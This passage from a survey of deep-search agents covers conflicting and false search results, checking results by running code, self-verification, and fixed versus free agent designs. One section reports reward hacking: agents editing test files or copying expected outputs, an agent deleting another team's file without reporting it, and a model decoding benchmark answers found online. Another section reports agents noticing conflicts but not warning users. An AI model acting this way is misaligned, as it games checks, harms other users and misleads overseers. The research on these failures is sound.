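| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. Luna often put the suggested name in its queries, and the keyword-based search tool returned pages about that name. A less literal search engine might reduce this effect. Qwen3-Next usually had the opposing evidence in its search results but didn't open it. The other three affected models opened it about as often as before, or slightly less, and still gave more wrong answers. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

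The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models stated their own guess before searching. The large losses may therefore come partly from deference to the user, and they are weaker evidence about an agent that checks its own guess.

Xiao and Yu then tried two instructions, one to search for evidence against the agent's leading answer and one to open at least one source for each candidate answer. Both helped the GPT-5.6 models. The first raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23.0 points, while the second barely changed it. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points from the first instruction even though it opened hardly any more opposing evidence. MiniMax M2.5 opened 7.0 points more of this evidence, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Pagadala and colleagues also told models to verify an earlier answer, and this mostly changed which kind of error they made. A developer who adds such an instruction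 should therefore measure final accuracy as well as how much the agent reads.

### Committing to a candidate too early

Early commitment also occurs on the real web. In *K-BROWSECOMP*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had Korean speakers write 300 difficult questions about Korean topics, then studied how agents failed on them. In one common pattern, which the paper calls candidate capture, the agent picks a plausible candidate before checking all the clues and then searches only for more about it.

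One question required the agent to identify a television drama and then find a song from its soundtrack, but the agent started with the clues about the song. It settled on the wrong drama, *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo*, and answered with "Trapped Heart", which is on that drama's soundtrack. In another case, the agent had to identify a company, then its brand, then a product that had won an award from the shop Olive Young. It started with the award winners, settled on the brands Clio, Goodal and Peripera, and listed their products. The right answer was a skincare pad from another brand, Abib.

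Agents also make the opposite mistake. One agent, asked for a K-pop group that met several conditions, looked up the conditions one by one but applied them to different groups. It answered Winner, which failed one condition, instead of Ladies' Code. Checking the final answer against every clue, as Zhao and colleagues do, should catch all three errors, as long as the verifier doesn't accept the agent's own account of which clues it has confirmed.

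More searching didn't reliably help. With a limit of ten searches, GPT-5.5 averaged 9.2 when it was wrong and 7.1 when it was right. On a sample of 100 questions, raising the limit to 20 changed Gemma's score from 29% to 28% and that of K-EXAONE, a Korean model, from 12% to 16%. Lee and colleagues tested only these two fairly weak models with the higher limit, so a stronger agent might benefit more.

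### Search results that conflict

Agents can also go wrong because the search results themselves point to different answers. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on natural-sounding questions for which a search returns conflicting, outdated or unhelpful pages. An agent may have to tell apart two events with similar names, for example, or notice that a page describes last year's record. The hardest set, SEAL-0, contains 111 questions that several models, including GPT-4.1 with browsing, failed on every one of 10 to 15 attempts. Models of that generation therefore score low partly because the researchers selected questions that such models had failed.

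Pham and colleagues measured a SEAL-0 score of 43.2% for GPT-5 in 2025. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* reports 53.0% for MiroThinker-1.7 and 61.3% for H1, the version with verifiers. H1 answered about nine more questions correctly, but as on BrowseComp, extra compute may account for some of the gain. The same results table lists GPT-5 at 51.4%, eight points above Pham and colleagues' figure, so small differences between teams' SEAL-0 scores mean little.

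People also find these questions hard. Five researchers with a search engine and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample from a set of 254 questions, and the best scored 64.0%. When they received five pages for each question, one with the right answer and four with wrong or misleading ones, the average rose only to 50.4%.

Search sometimes made models less accurate. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of the 254 questions correctly from memory, but only 11.0% when software added Google results to its prompt. Models trained to use search themselves usually improved with it. More thinking didn't reliably help. At low, medium and high effort, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% on SEAL-0. These scores differ by only a few questions, so they don't show that extra thinking does harm. When Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the pages that supported the right answer, it got 48.0% right, so conflicting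 pages explain only part of the difficulty.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) examined ordinary search results, and annotators found conflicts for 297 of 458 queries. Most were differences of opinion, outdated facts, or compatible details that differed. Only five involved misinformation. The researchers chose the queries, so these rates aren't typical of all searches, but they suggest that an agent will need to compare dates and names more often than it needs to detect misinformation.

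### False pages

False pages are rare in ordinary search results, but agents often believe them. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with a search tool on 418 factual questions. Software rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer, such as that Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, is the current one. The agents gave the false answer 68.0% of the time. On questions that a model had answered correctly from memory, it switched to the false answer 56.4% of the time. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave the false answer about half the time on a smaller set of questions.

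After a search, agents changed even answers that can't go out of date. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II. Trusting search results over memory is often right, because facts such as who leads a country may have changed since the model's training. In this test, the agent may also have had no true page to compare with.

The agents rarely told the user about the problem, even though the model had sometimes noticed it. In the search test and a similar one with a code tool, only 4.2% of answers containing false content came with a warning. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning from such searches, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user.

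*DRNOISE* (2026) is a stricter test because the true evidence stays available. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must name the supplier that held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of business records lead to Brindle Components, but that answer doesn't appear in any single record. The researchers added one short trade review that names Orison Fabrication instead.

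| Model | Accuracy without the false page | With it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every run, but it stopped searching sooner. It averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and collected a complete set of records in 16% of runs instead of 45%. The appearance of the false page mattered less than one might expect. GPT-5.4 got 12 of the 100 tasks right whether the page was a trade review or an official-looking audit report, and 35 when it was a hesitant post on an anonymous forum.

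The test is deliberately harsh, because the false answer is stated outright while the agent has to piece together the true one. On the open web, a page often states the true answer too. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 tasks right. The large drops therefore apply mainly to research where the agent has to work out an answer that no source states, for example by comparing a company's accounts with its press releases.

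False pages can also mislead agents that write reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), misleading documents led to false conclusions in research reports, even though five models with web search had each classified all of them as misleading. Models seem to recognise a false page more easily when asked about it than during a longer task.

### When agreement between pages is evidence

Finding a second page that agrees with the first helps only if the second page could have been right when the first was wrong. Suppose a page gives a certain release year with probability 0.8 if that year is right, and with probability 0.1 if it is wrong. One such page multiplies the odds that the year is right by 8, so an agent that started from even odds should be 89% sure. A second page with separate information multiplies the odds by 8 again, which raises this to 98%, but a page that copied the first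 leaves it at 89%.

The agent usually doesn't know which of these is true. If $c$ is the chance that the second page copied the first, its agreement multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{c + 0.8\,(1-c)}{c + 0.1\,(1-c)}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, this is about 1.6, and the agent should be 93% sure. An even chance of copying removes more than half of the gain. A dozen fan sites may have copied a game's release year from the same encyclopedia article, but a magazine review from the time and the publisher's catalogue probably have separate origins.

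Search results can be linked by how they were selected, as well as by copying. *SafeSearch* (2025) distinguishes unreliable websites from unreliable search results. A sponsored page may be accurate and still appear near the top because someone paid for it. A set of results can therefore be one-sided even if every site is honest, and a second search with similar words may only return the same selection.

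Counting pages can also fail when the agent has plenty of true evidence. In the supplier task, it would wrongly pick Orison Fabrication, because the trade review is the only page that names a winner. The two sets of records both lead to the right answer, but the researchers wrote them to agree and acknowledge that they aren't statistically independent. The task tests whether an agent can reason from records, so it doesn't show whether agents can tell when real pages share an origin.

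The same reasoning applies to an agent's own attempts, whose agreement adds little if they all relied on one page.

### Remedies that researchers have measured

Yang and colleagues tested several remedies on six of their models. The table shows how often agents gave the false answer when search results were false, and how accurate they were when results were true.

| Remedy | Gave the false answer | Accuracy with true results |
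|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% |
| Tell the agent to compare results with what it knows | 67.6% | 90.9% |
| Tell it to verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% |
| Tell it to report conflicts | 72.0% | 93.3% |

The instruction to compare results with memory reduced false answers the most, but it also made the agent doubt true results. It cuts false answers by 7.8 points when the results are false and lowers accuracy by 3.3 points when they are true. Even if every false answer it prevents becomes a right one, it raises overall accuracy only when more than $3.3/(3.3+7.8)$, or about 30%, of questions bring up false results. In ordinary searches the share is probably far lower. The instruction to verify had no measured loss of accuracy on average, so it is the better default, although its benefit is small.

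Labelling the false results as having low reliability reduced false answers to 70.3%, but this requires someone to know which results are unreliable. The most effective training method used pairs of responses and favoured the one that resisted the false content. It lowered Qwen3-30B's rate of false answers from 83.1% to 78.4%, but also lowered its accuracy with true results by 1.7 points. *ReSeek* (2025) trains a search agent to pause during a search, judge its evidence and change its approach if necessary. This improved results on ordinary question sets, but those results are weak evidence of whether the agent would reject a convincing false page.

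In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 tasks out of 100, while more specific instructions to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67. The researchers wrote the specific instructions knowing what the false pages looked like, so the gain is probably close to the best case. An agent that distrusted every summary would also waste many tool calls on the open web, where most summaries are probably accurate.

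The largest improvement came from removing the search. With all the records and the false page in its context, GPT-5.4 got 91 tasks right. It can therefore usually detect that the records contradict the page, but during a search it often stops before it has collected them.

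## Running code and checking its results

An agent that has found the right page may still need to calculate something from it. GAIA's ice-cream question requires comparing two butterfat percentages, and the astronaut question requires comparing how long each member of a group spent in space. Language models make mistakes in long calculations, so many agents write a short program instead. They also use code to sort and filter tables, and to read files such as spreadsheets. According to *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, MiroThinker can download a file directly to the machine that runs its code. The model then only has to read the few lines its program prints, instead of a table with thousands of rows.

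Code can also filter search results before they reach the context. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) compares two Claude models with and without filtering. On BrowseComp, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 46.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.3% to 61.6% for Opus 4.6. On DeepSearchQA, where the agent must find every item on a list, both models gained about 7 points. The models read 24% fewer tokens on average, but Opus 4.6 cost more overall. Without filtering, the models had to read full pages, so an agent that already has summaries or saved files would probably gain less. A filter, like a summary, can also drop a detail that the agent needs later.

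### The machine and what it returns

The program runs in a sandbox, a machine isolated so that faulty code can't damage the rest of the system. Sandboxes differ in ways that affect how an agent should work. The one in *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) limits each program to 30 seconds and 1 GB of memory and starts afresh with every call, so the agent has to reload a table in each call that uses it. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) uses a session that keeps its settings and working folder between commands. If a command takes longer than 10 seconds, the agent can wait or interrupt it. Anthropic's sandbox for developers has no internet access, so the agent needs another tool to fetch a table from the web.

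When the program ends, the agent gets the program's printed output, any error messages, and a return code, which is 0 if the program finished normally. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated medical data, also gives the agent a list of the files in the working folder.

Harnesses cut long output before it reaches the model. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the harness keeps only the first and last 10,000 characters of any output over 30,000. If the agent prints a long table and the row it needs is in the middle, that row is cut. MiroThinker's harness marks where it cut the output, so the model can respond with a narrower request.

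A program can run without error, giving a return code of 0, and still produce the wrong answer. In an example from the documentation for Anthropic's *code execution tool*, a program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the numbers 1 to 10. It prints 5.5 for the mean and 2.87 for the standard deviation, and returns 0. The function it uses treats the ten numbers as the whole population. If they were a sample from a larger population, the standard deviation should be 3.03, but the program would still print 2.87 and return 0.

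### A wrong number without an error

Suppose an agent has to find which of three ferry ports handled the most passengers in 2019. It downloads this invented table, which gives passengers in thousands.

| Port | Code | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port A | A01 | 410 | 520 | 480 |
| Port B | B01 | 390 | 470 | 540 |
| Port C | C01 | 300 | 310 | 320 |

The agent treats each row as a name followed by figures for three years, so it looks for the 2019 figures in the fourth column. That column is `row[3]` because Python counts from 0.

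```python
import csv
rows = list(csv.reader(open("ferries.csv")))
best = max(rows[1:], key=lambda row: int(row[3]))
print(best[0], best[3])
```

The program prints "Port A 520" and returns 0. But the port codes shift each year's figures one column to the right, so the program compares the figures for 2018. The right answer is Port B, with 540,000 passengers.

Running the program again gives the same answer. If the agent writes a test on the same assumption, such as one that checks that no value in `row[3]` is higher than 520, that test also passes. To expose the mistake, the agent can print the column's heading, `rows[0][3]`, which is 2018. It can also compare one figure with a source outside the program. If Port A's annual report gives 480,000 passengers for 2019, 520,000 must be the figure for something else.

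An error message would have made this much easier. If the agent had asked for a column called "passengers_2019", Python would have raised an error naming the missing column. The agent could then have printed the headings and corrected the name. In *CodeV* (2025), which covers models that analyse images with code, the sandbox sends such errors back to the model, which can rewrite the program or carry on without it. The output "Port A 520" gives the agent no reason to look again, because 520 is a believable number and Port A is one of the three ports in the question.

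### How often agents pass their own wrong work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents check their work by running code. The study tested ten models as terminal agents, which work by typing commands, on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, each of which has an official grading program. The tasks aren't web searches, but like search agents, terminal agents must decide whether a result is right.

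An agent often changes its work after a check, so the final grade doesn't show whether the check was accurate. The researchers therefore graded the first complete solution as well. Three language models read the record of each attempt, without seeing the official grade, and marked the tool call that first completed a solution. A solution counted as complete if the agent could have submitted it, even if it was wrong. The researchers used the majority's choice, replayed the commands up to that point on a fresh machine, and ran the official grader there. The replay worked for 98% of the attempts. The marking is less certain, since all three models chose the same tool call only 74% of the time.

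The agents checked their solutions by running tests, trying a program on an input, compiling it, querying a service or inspecting a file. Simply stating that the work looked correct didn't count as a check. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that $n + m = m + n$ in Coq, a language whose compiler checks proofs. It filled the two gaps and compiled the file. The compiler reported an error on line 13, so the agent replaced the faulty step and compiled again successfully (return code 0). The official grader accepted the result. Compiling was a strong check here because the task was to produce a proof that compiles, but most tasks have requirements that no single command can confirm.

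| Measure | Average over ten models |
|---|---|
| First complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the first checks exposed an error | 61.4% |
| Right solutions that passed the first checks | 90.3% |
| Solutions with a reported error that really were wrong | 92.7% |
| Solutions that passed and really were right | 51.5% |
| Correctly detected errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.4% |

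Of the solutions that passed the agent's own checks, 48.5% failed the official grade, partly because most first solutions were wrong. Out of 100 first solutions, about 32 were right, and 29 of those passed the agent's checks. About 26 of the 68 wrong ones passed too. A pass is better evidence that a solution is right when the model is stronger, but it is still far from proof. Among solutions that passed, 70% were wrong for Qwen3.5-9B and 33% for Opus 4.8.

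The 48.5% figure includes some very weak checks, such as those that passed if the output file merely existed. The figure also covers only the first round of checks, and agents often found more errors later. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 40.6% on its first solutions to 77.2% at the end. By the study's rates, fixing errors that the first checks exposed accounts for only about 20 of those 37 points.

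Stronger models missed more of their errors but repaired a larger share of those they found. GPT-5.5's first checks exposed half of its wrong solutions, and it repaired 75% of those. Qwen3.5-9B's first checks exposed 70%, but it repaired only 24% of those. A weaker model's mistakes are probably more obvious, such as programs that crash. Luo, Wei and colleagues emphasize that repair rates and final accuracy correlate at 0.98 across the ten models. This is weaker evidence that repair is important than it seems, because repairs count towards final accuracy and a better model is likely to do well on both.

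### Training on the agent's own mistakes

When a stronger model writes an entire training example, the example shows how to check the stronger model's work, which contains different mistakes from those of the smaller model being trained. Luo, Wei and colleagues developed Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation, in which the smaller model, the student, first produces a complete solution itself. GLM-5.2, the teacher, then takes over on the same machine, with an instruction to check the solution, repair any fault and check again. The researchers keep the attempts that pass the official grader, delete the instruction, and train the student to imitate only the teacher's part.

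For comparison, they trained the same students on attempts the teacher made from start to finish. Both sets covered the same tasks and had about 7,500 examples. The second test in the table, SWE-bench Verified, consists of bugs in real software projects and is unlike the training tasks.

| Student and test | Before training | Teacher's whole attempts | Teacher's checks of the student's work |
|---|---|---|---|
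| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The new method did better than whole attempts in all six rows, and it avoided most of the damage that whole attempts did on SWE-bench Verified. Each score is an average of three runs, and most differences are much larger than the variation between runs.

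Better checking explains only part of the gain. On average, the students' first solutions improved by 5.5 points, even though the training covered only what happens after a first solution. The improvement from first solution to final answer grew by a further 7.2 points, but this figure doesn't separate finding more errors from repairing them better.

Another experiment tested whether the mistakes need to be the student's own. Qwen3.5-9B, the student, scored 33.3% after training on the teacher's checks of the student's solutions and 29.2% after training on checks of the teacher's solutions. Training on checks of two other models' solutions gave scores in between, but those scores varied by 4 to 5 points from run to run. Using the student's own mistakes probably helps, though this experiment alone isn't enough to confirm it. The method could also suit search agents if a known answer replaced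 the official grader.

### Why DeepVerifier helped less with files

Ten rounds of DeepVerifier's feedback raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by about 11 points on GAIA's web tasks but only about one point on its file and reasoning tasks.

One reason may be that Wan, Fang and colleagues instructed the verifier to summarize online sources, not calculations. For the ferry question, the summary would probably include the table and "Port A, 520,000", but not `row[3]`, so the later steps would have no sign of the mistake. The verifier can run code, but it could redo the calculation only if one of its three questions called for that.

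Another likely reason is that the questions rely on outside sources, and no web page would show which column a program read. The verifier's list of typical failures also comes from a benchmark about gathering information on the web.

The gap may also be partly chance. It reflects a gain of ten questions out of 90 on the web tasks and one out of about 75 on the others. GPT-4.1 showed no gap, gaining two questions in each group, but gains that small are weak evidence. The 8-billion-parameter model trained for DeepVerifier gained 6.7 points on the web tasks and 4.0 on the others.

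### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can also deliberately satisfy a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives agents programming problems where they can copy the expected outputs into their programs or edit the test files.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that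 another team was still using and didn't report it.

The scores range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an error range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the best models mean little. The score also doesn't measure whether the agent's work is right, because an honest mistake, such as reading the wrong column, doesn't count as cheating.

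The check itself can encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In a team that shares its records, a verifier should therefore remove a cheat from the record as well as reject it.

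Search agents can also cheat by looking up a benchmark's answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026*, an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, then found and decoded the answers online. MiroThinker's developers block websites that they know contain benchmark answers. Cheating also occurs outside search. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all its capability tests.

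Adding more tests may not be the best defence against cheating. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model judge was very good at detecting clear cases, while tests hidden from the agent added little.

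## Fixed procedures compared with letting the agent choose each step

Many methods for checking and retrying use rules that a designer sets in advance. Marco's harness runs a check whenever the agent proposes an answer, and DeepVerifier follows the same five steps for every answer it judges. Such rules guarantee that a useful step happens, but they also apply where the step doesn't help. Restarts, for example, raised Marco's score on BrowseComp, but its score on xBench-DeepSearch was lower with them.

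### From a fixed workflow to a free agent

In a fixed workflow, the software follows a sequence of steps set by the designer, whatever the agent finds. A model still writes the queries and summaries, but it can't add a step, skip one or go back unless the designer allowed for it. At the other extreme, the model chooses every tool call and decides when to stop. Most deep-search agents fall in between, because the model picks each call within limits the harness enforces.

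United Nations University's *Multi-Agent Multi-Model Deep Research Engine* is close to a fixed workflow. A model writes a research plan, the user reviews and edits it, and the software then researches the subtopics one by one. After each subtopic, it either moves on to the next or starts compiling the report. *GPT Researcher*, an open project that produces reports with citations, is inspired by Plan-and-Solve, a method in which a model writes a plan and then carries it out.

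Salesforce's *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) trained agents that choose every tool call themselves. Two other designs try to combine the structure of a team with some freedom. *EvoMAS* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses a small trained program to pick a new group of agents at each stage of a task. *Chain-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to switch between the roles that separate agents play in a team.

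| System | What the designer fixes | What the system chooses as it runs |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations University's engine | The order of the steps | The subtopics and the text |
| DeepVerifier | Five steps and at most three questions | The questions, and how to look up the answers |
| EvoMAS | A pool of agents and up to three layers per stage | Which agents work at each stage |
| Chain-of-Agents | A list of roles and tools | Which role or tool comes next |
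| Marco | Checks, restarts and a limit of 600 tool calls | Each tool call |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | Restarts, a turn limit and how many tool results stay in the context | Each tool call |
| SFR-DeepResearch | Three tools and a memory limit | Each tool call, and what to keep in memory |

Researchers don't agree on which designs are rigid. Nguyen and colleagues describe teams with fixed roles as static, while *Chain-of-Agents* uses the same word for the ReAct loop of thought, tool call and observation. The model can choose any tool call next within that loop, and this freedom matters more for a search than the fixed order of the steps.

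The number of agents in a system is separate from how freely they choose their steps. A single agent can follow a fixed script, and a lead agent can decide which helpers to call. Comparing single-agent and multi-agent systems therefore gives only indirect evidence about fixed procedures.

### When a page shows that the plan is wrong

Suppose the question is when the bridge opened that replaced one destroyed by a flood at Town T in 1909. The town and its bridges are invented. A fixed workflow might handle the question like this:

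| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A model writes three tasks: name the destroyed bridge, find the bridge that now stands on its site, and find when that bridge opened | Three tasks |
| Search | The software runs one query for each task | The Mill Bridge, a footbridge on the same site, and a local-history page about the footbridge |
| Extract | A model looks on the page for the year the footbridge opened | 1964 |
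| Verify | Another model checks whether the page supports "the footbridge opened in 1964" | Supported |
| Answer | The software returns the year | 1964 |

The local-history page also states that the council built the replacement two kilometres upstream and that the footbridge came decades later. The answer is wrong because the plan relied on the replacement being on the old site. The extraction step was set up to extract only a year, so it omitted these details, and the verifier then confirmed a statement that was true but concerned a different bridge from the one in the question.

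An agent that chooses its own steps can correct the plan if it notices the problem. After reading the sentence, it can abandon the second task, search for the upstream bridge and find that it opened in, say, 1912. But it may also overlook the sentence, or settle on the footbridge and interpret everything else to fit, as GLM 5.1 did with Uttarakhand.

A workflow can recover only from the kinds of problems its designer anticipated. The designer could add a path from verification back to planning, but this would work only if the verifier checked the answer against the original question and the extraction step passed on facts that conflict with the plan. Having a user review the plan first probably wouldn't help, because the assumption looks reasonable until someone reads the page.

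The benchmark *VeriWeb* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much early mistakes reduce an agent's success. Its 302 tasks have about four parts each, and later parts depend on earlier ones. With a simple search tool, GPT-5 completed 9.9% of the tasks when it started from scratch and 15.6% when it was given the right answer to the first part. The first part usually asks for a list, so the gain also comes from the agent having less work to do.

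### The case for freedom

Nguyen and colleagues expect a single agent to cope better with unfamiliar tasks because no predefined workflow constrains it. They acknowledge that a team of agents with a predefined workflow can be more accurate and efficient on the tasks it was designed for. A developer can also use the single agent as one member of a larger team.

Nguyen and colleagues' agents have only a search tool, a page reader and a code runner. The page reader removes all links, so the agent can find new pages only by searching. They kept the tools basic because they think an agent learns less in training if its tools do too much of the work. They got their largest gains with SFR-DR-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model trained from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. It scored 66.0% on GAIA, close to the 67.4% of OpenAI's deep research agent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic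 questions, it scored 28.7%, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's agent and 17.3% for gpt-oss-20b.

These scores show that a fairly small agent that chooses its own steps can compete with a commercial product, but not that a fixed workflow would have done worse with the same model. The closest comparison comes from a group of agents that all start from the model QwQ-32B. FRAMES is a set of questions that require combining facts from several pages.

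| Agent | Design | FRAMES | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDeepSearch | Several agents | 54.1% | – |
| WebThinker | Several agents | 35.5% | 48.5% |
| WebShaper | One agent | 69.4% | 48.5% |
| SFR-DR-32B | One agent | 72.0% | 52.4% |

The single agents are far ahead on FRAMES, but on GAIA they lead by at most about four questions out of 103. The agents also differ in training, tools and prompts. The labels are uncertain too, because Nguyen and colleagues count a tool as another agent if it uses a language model to extract information. By that definition, MiroThinker-1.7 would be a team, although its developers call it a single agent.

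Nguyen and colleagues also tested a change in prompt format. The usual format presents each tool call and result as a separate turn in a conversation. They instead put the question, the calls and the results into one message and removed the model's earlier thoughts. Before any further training, this raised QwQ-32B's score on FRAMES from 58.0% to 68.0%. Reinforcement learning then added only 4 points. The agent chose every step in both formats, so the experiment measures the effect of the format, not of the agent's freedom to choose. When two systems differ in both procedure and prompt, a 10-point format effect could easily hide an effect of the procedure or be mistaken for one.

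An agent that chooses each step can also learn to take useless ones. Without a correction for length, one of the SFR agents learned to repeat identical tool calls, and its accuracy fell. Nguyen and colleagues think this happened because longer attempts have more steps and so influence training more. They therefore calculate the advantage as in GRPO and divide it by the number of steps in the attempt. For example, if two correct attempts each had an advantage of 1.73 per step, and one took 10 steps while the other took 40, the longer attempt would have four times as much total weight. After the division, each step gets 0.173 in the short attempt and 0.043 in the long one, so both attempts have a total weight of 1.73.

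In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, MiroMind gives a second argument for letting the agent choose each step. One stage of MiroThinker-1.7's training uses pairs of attempts at the same question and makes the model more likely to produce the preferred one, which MiroMind chooses by whether its final answer is right. Some earlier projects also required a certain plan length, number of steps or reasoning template, but MiroMind found that such requirements can bias the model and make it less adaptable.

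The training still requires some patterns, since the preferred attempts must include an explicit plan and coherent reasoning. An earlier stage also teaches planning from examples filtered by a model, which rejects plans that, for instance, copy the question into the search box or guess at a name too soon.

MiroMind doesn't compare training with and without a required pattern. It reports that, on average over five benchmarks, MiroThinker-1.7-mini performed 16.7% better than an earlier model of the same size and took 43.0% fewer turns. It attributes this mainly to added practice in planning, reasoning and summarizing, so the result is weak evidence of how the choice of preferred attempts affects performance.

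### What fixed rules are good for

A fixed workflow has a predictable cost. If the bridge workflow runs one search and opens two pages for each of its three tasks, and then makes one more call to verify the answer, it uses at most

$$3 \times (1+2) + 1 = 10$$

tool calls. MiroThinker-1.7, by contrast, can take up to 1,800 turns on a BrowseComp question, counting its restarts. A lower limit would make a free agent's cost more predictable, at the risk of stopping it too early.

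Fixed steps are also easier to audit. If a company requires a person to approve the sources before a report goes out, ordinary software can block the report until someone has done so, whereas a model given the same instruction might skip the step. For approval processes with several steps, the search software vendor Elastic suggests LangGraph, a tool for coding workflows as graphs. For long research tasks, it suggests Deep Agents, in which the model plans the work and can delegate some of it to other agents. Elastic gives no measured comparison to support this advice.

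Deep Agents runs on top of LangGraph and returns a compiled graph, so a project that moves from a hand-coded workflow to planning by the model can still use coded structure and keep features such as saved checkpoints. The main change is that the model makes decisions the programmer used to make.

Rules can also make up for a model's weaknesses. When an SFR agent built on QwQ or Qwen3 came close to its memory limit, the harness rejected every tool call except the one that condenses the memory, though the model still decided what to keep. Marco's compulsory checks are another example. Similarly, typed actions fix how a single action runs but let the agent decide when to use it.

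Some models also make few tool calls when left to choose each step. On Humanity's Last Exam, SFR-DR-20B made up to ten times as many tool calls as the agents built on QwQ and Qwen3, which answered many questions without searching. A workflow with a compulsory search would have forced them to look something up, but it isn't clear that this would have helped, since many of the questions mainly test reasoning.

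### One agent and several agents on VeriWeb

Teams of agents mostly don't do well on VeriWeb, which suggests that structure doesn't reliably help weaker models. VeriWeb tested models with a simple search tool, with a browser, and in OWL, a framework in which several agents work together. It scored each setup by the share of tasks it completed and the share of required items that were correct in its answers.

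| Model and setup | Tasks completed | Items right |
|---|---|---|
| o3, search tool | 6.0% | 26.1% |
| o3, browser | 6.6% | 26.7% |
| o3, several agents | 7.6% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5, search tool | 9.9% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5, browser | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5, several agents | 5.3% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, browser | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, several agents | 2.3% | 8.0% |

With o3, the team completed about five more tasks than the search agent, which could be chance. With GPT-5, the team completed about 14 fewer tasks than the search agent and got less than half as many items right. DeepSeek-V3.1, the weakest of these models, also got fewer items right in a team than with a browser. But the setups also differ in their tools. The search agents receive only text, while the browser agents and the teams also handle images and page controls. GPT-5 did about as badly with a browser as in a team,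 so the tools may have caused its poor results. The developers ran each setup only once.

GPT-5 also sorted the agents' mistakes into four types.

| Failure | Example | o3, search tool | o3, several agents | GPT-5, search tool | GPT-5, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Calling a silkscreen work an oil painting | 62% | 42% | 46% | 19% |
| Incomplete result | Leaving the most expensive oil painting of 2022 off a list | 31% | 41% | 42% | 60% |
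| Retrieval failure | Giving no figure for a city's congestion charge | 4% | 8% | 6% | 13% |
| Irrelevant result | Giving traffic speeds instead of the percentage reduction | 3% | 9% | 6% | 8% |

Teams had a smaller share of false statements and a larger share of missing items. An agent that reports fewer items has fewer chances to get one wrong, so the smaller share of false statements doesn't necessarily mean that teams check their facts better. GPT-5's team produced 93 fewer cases of misinformation than its search agent but 85 more incomplete results, and its share of correct items was half the search agent's. The team probably produced less misinformation because it returned too little, rather than because it checked more carefully.

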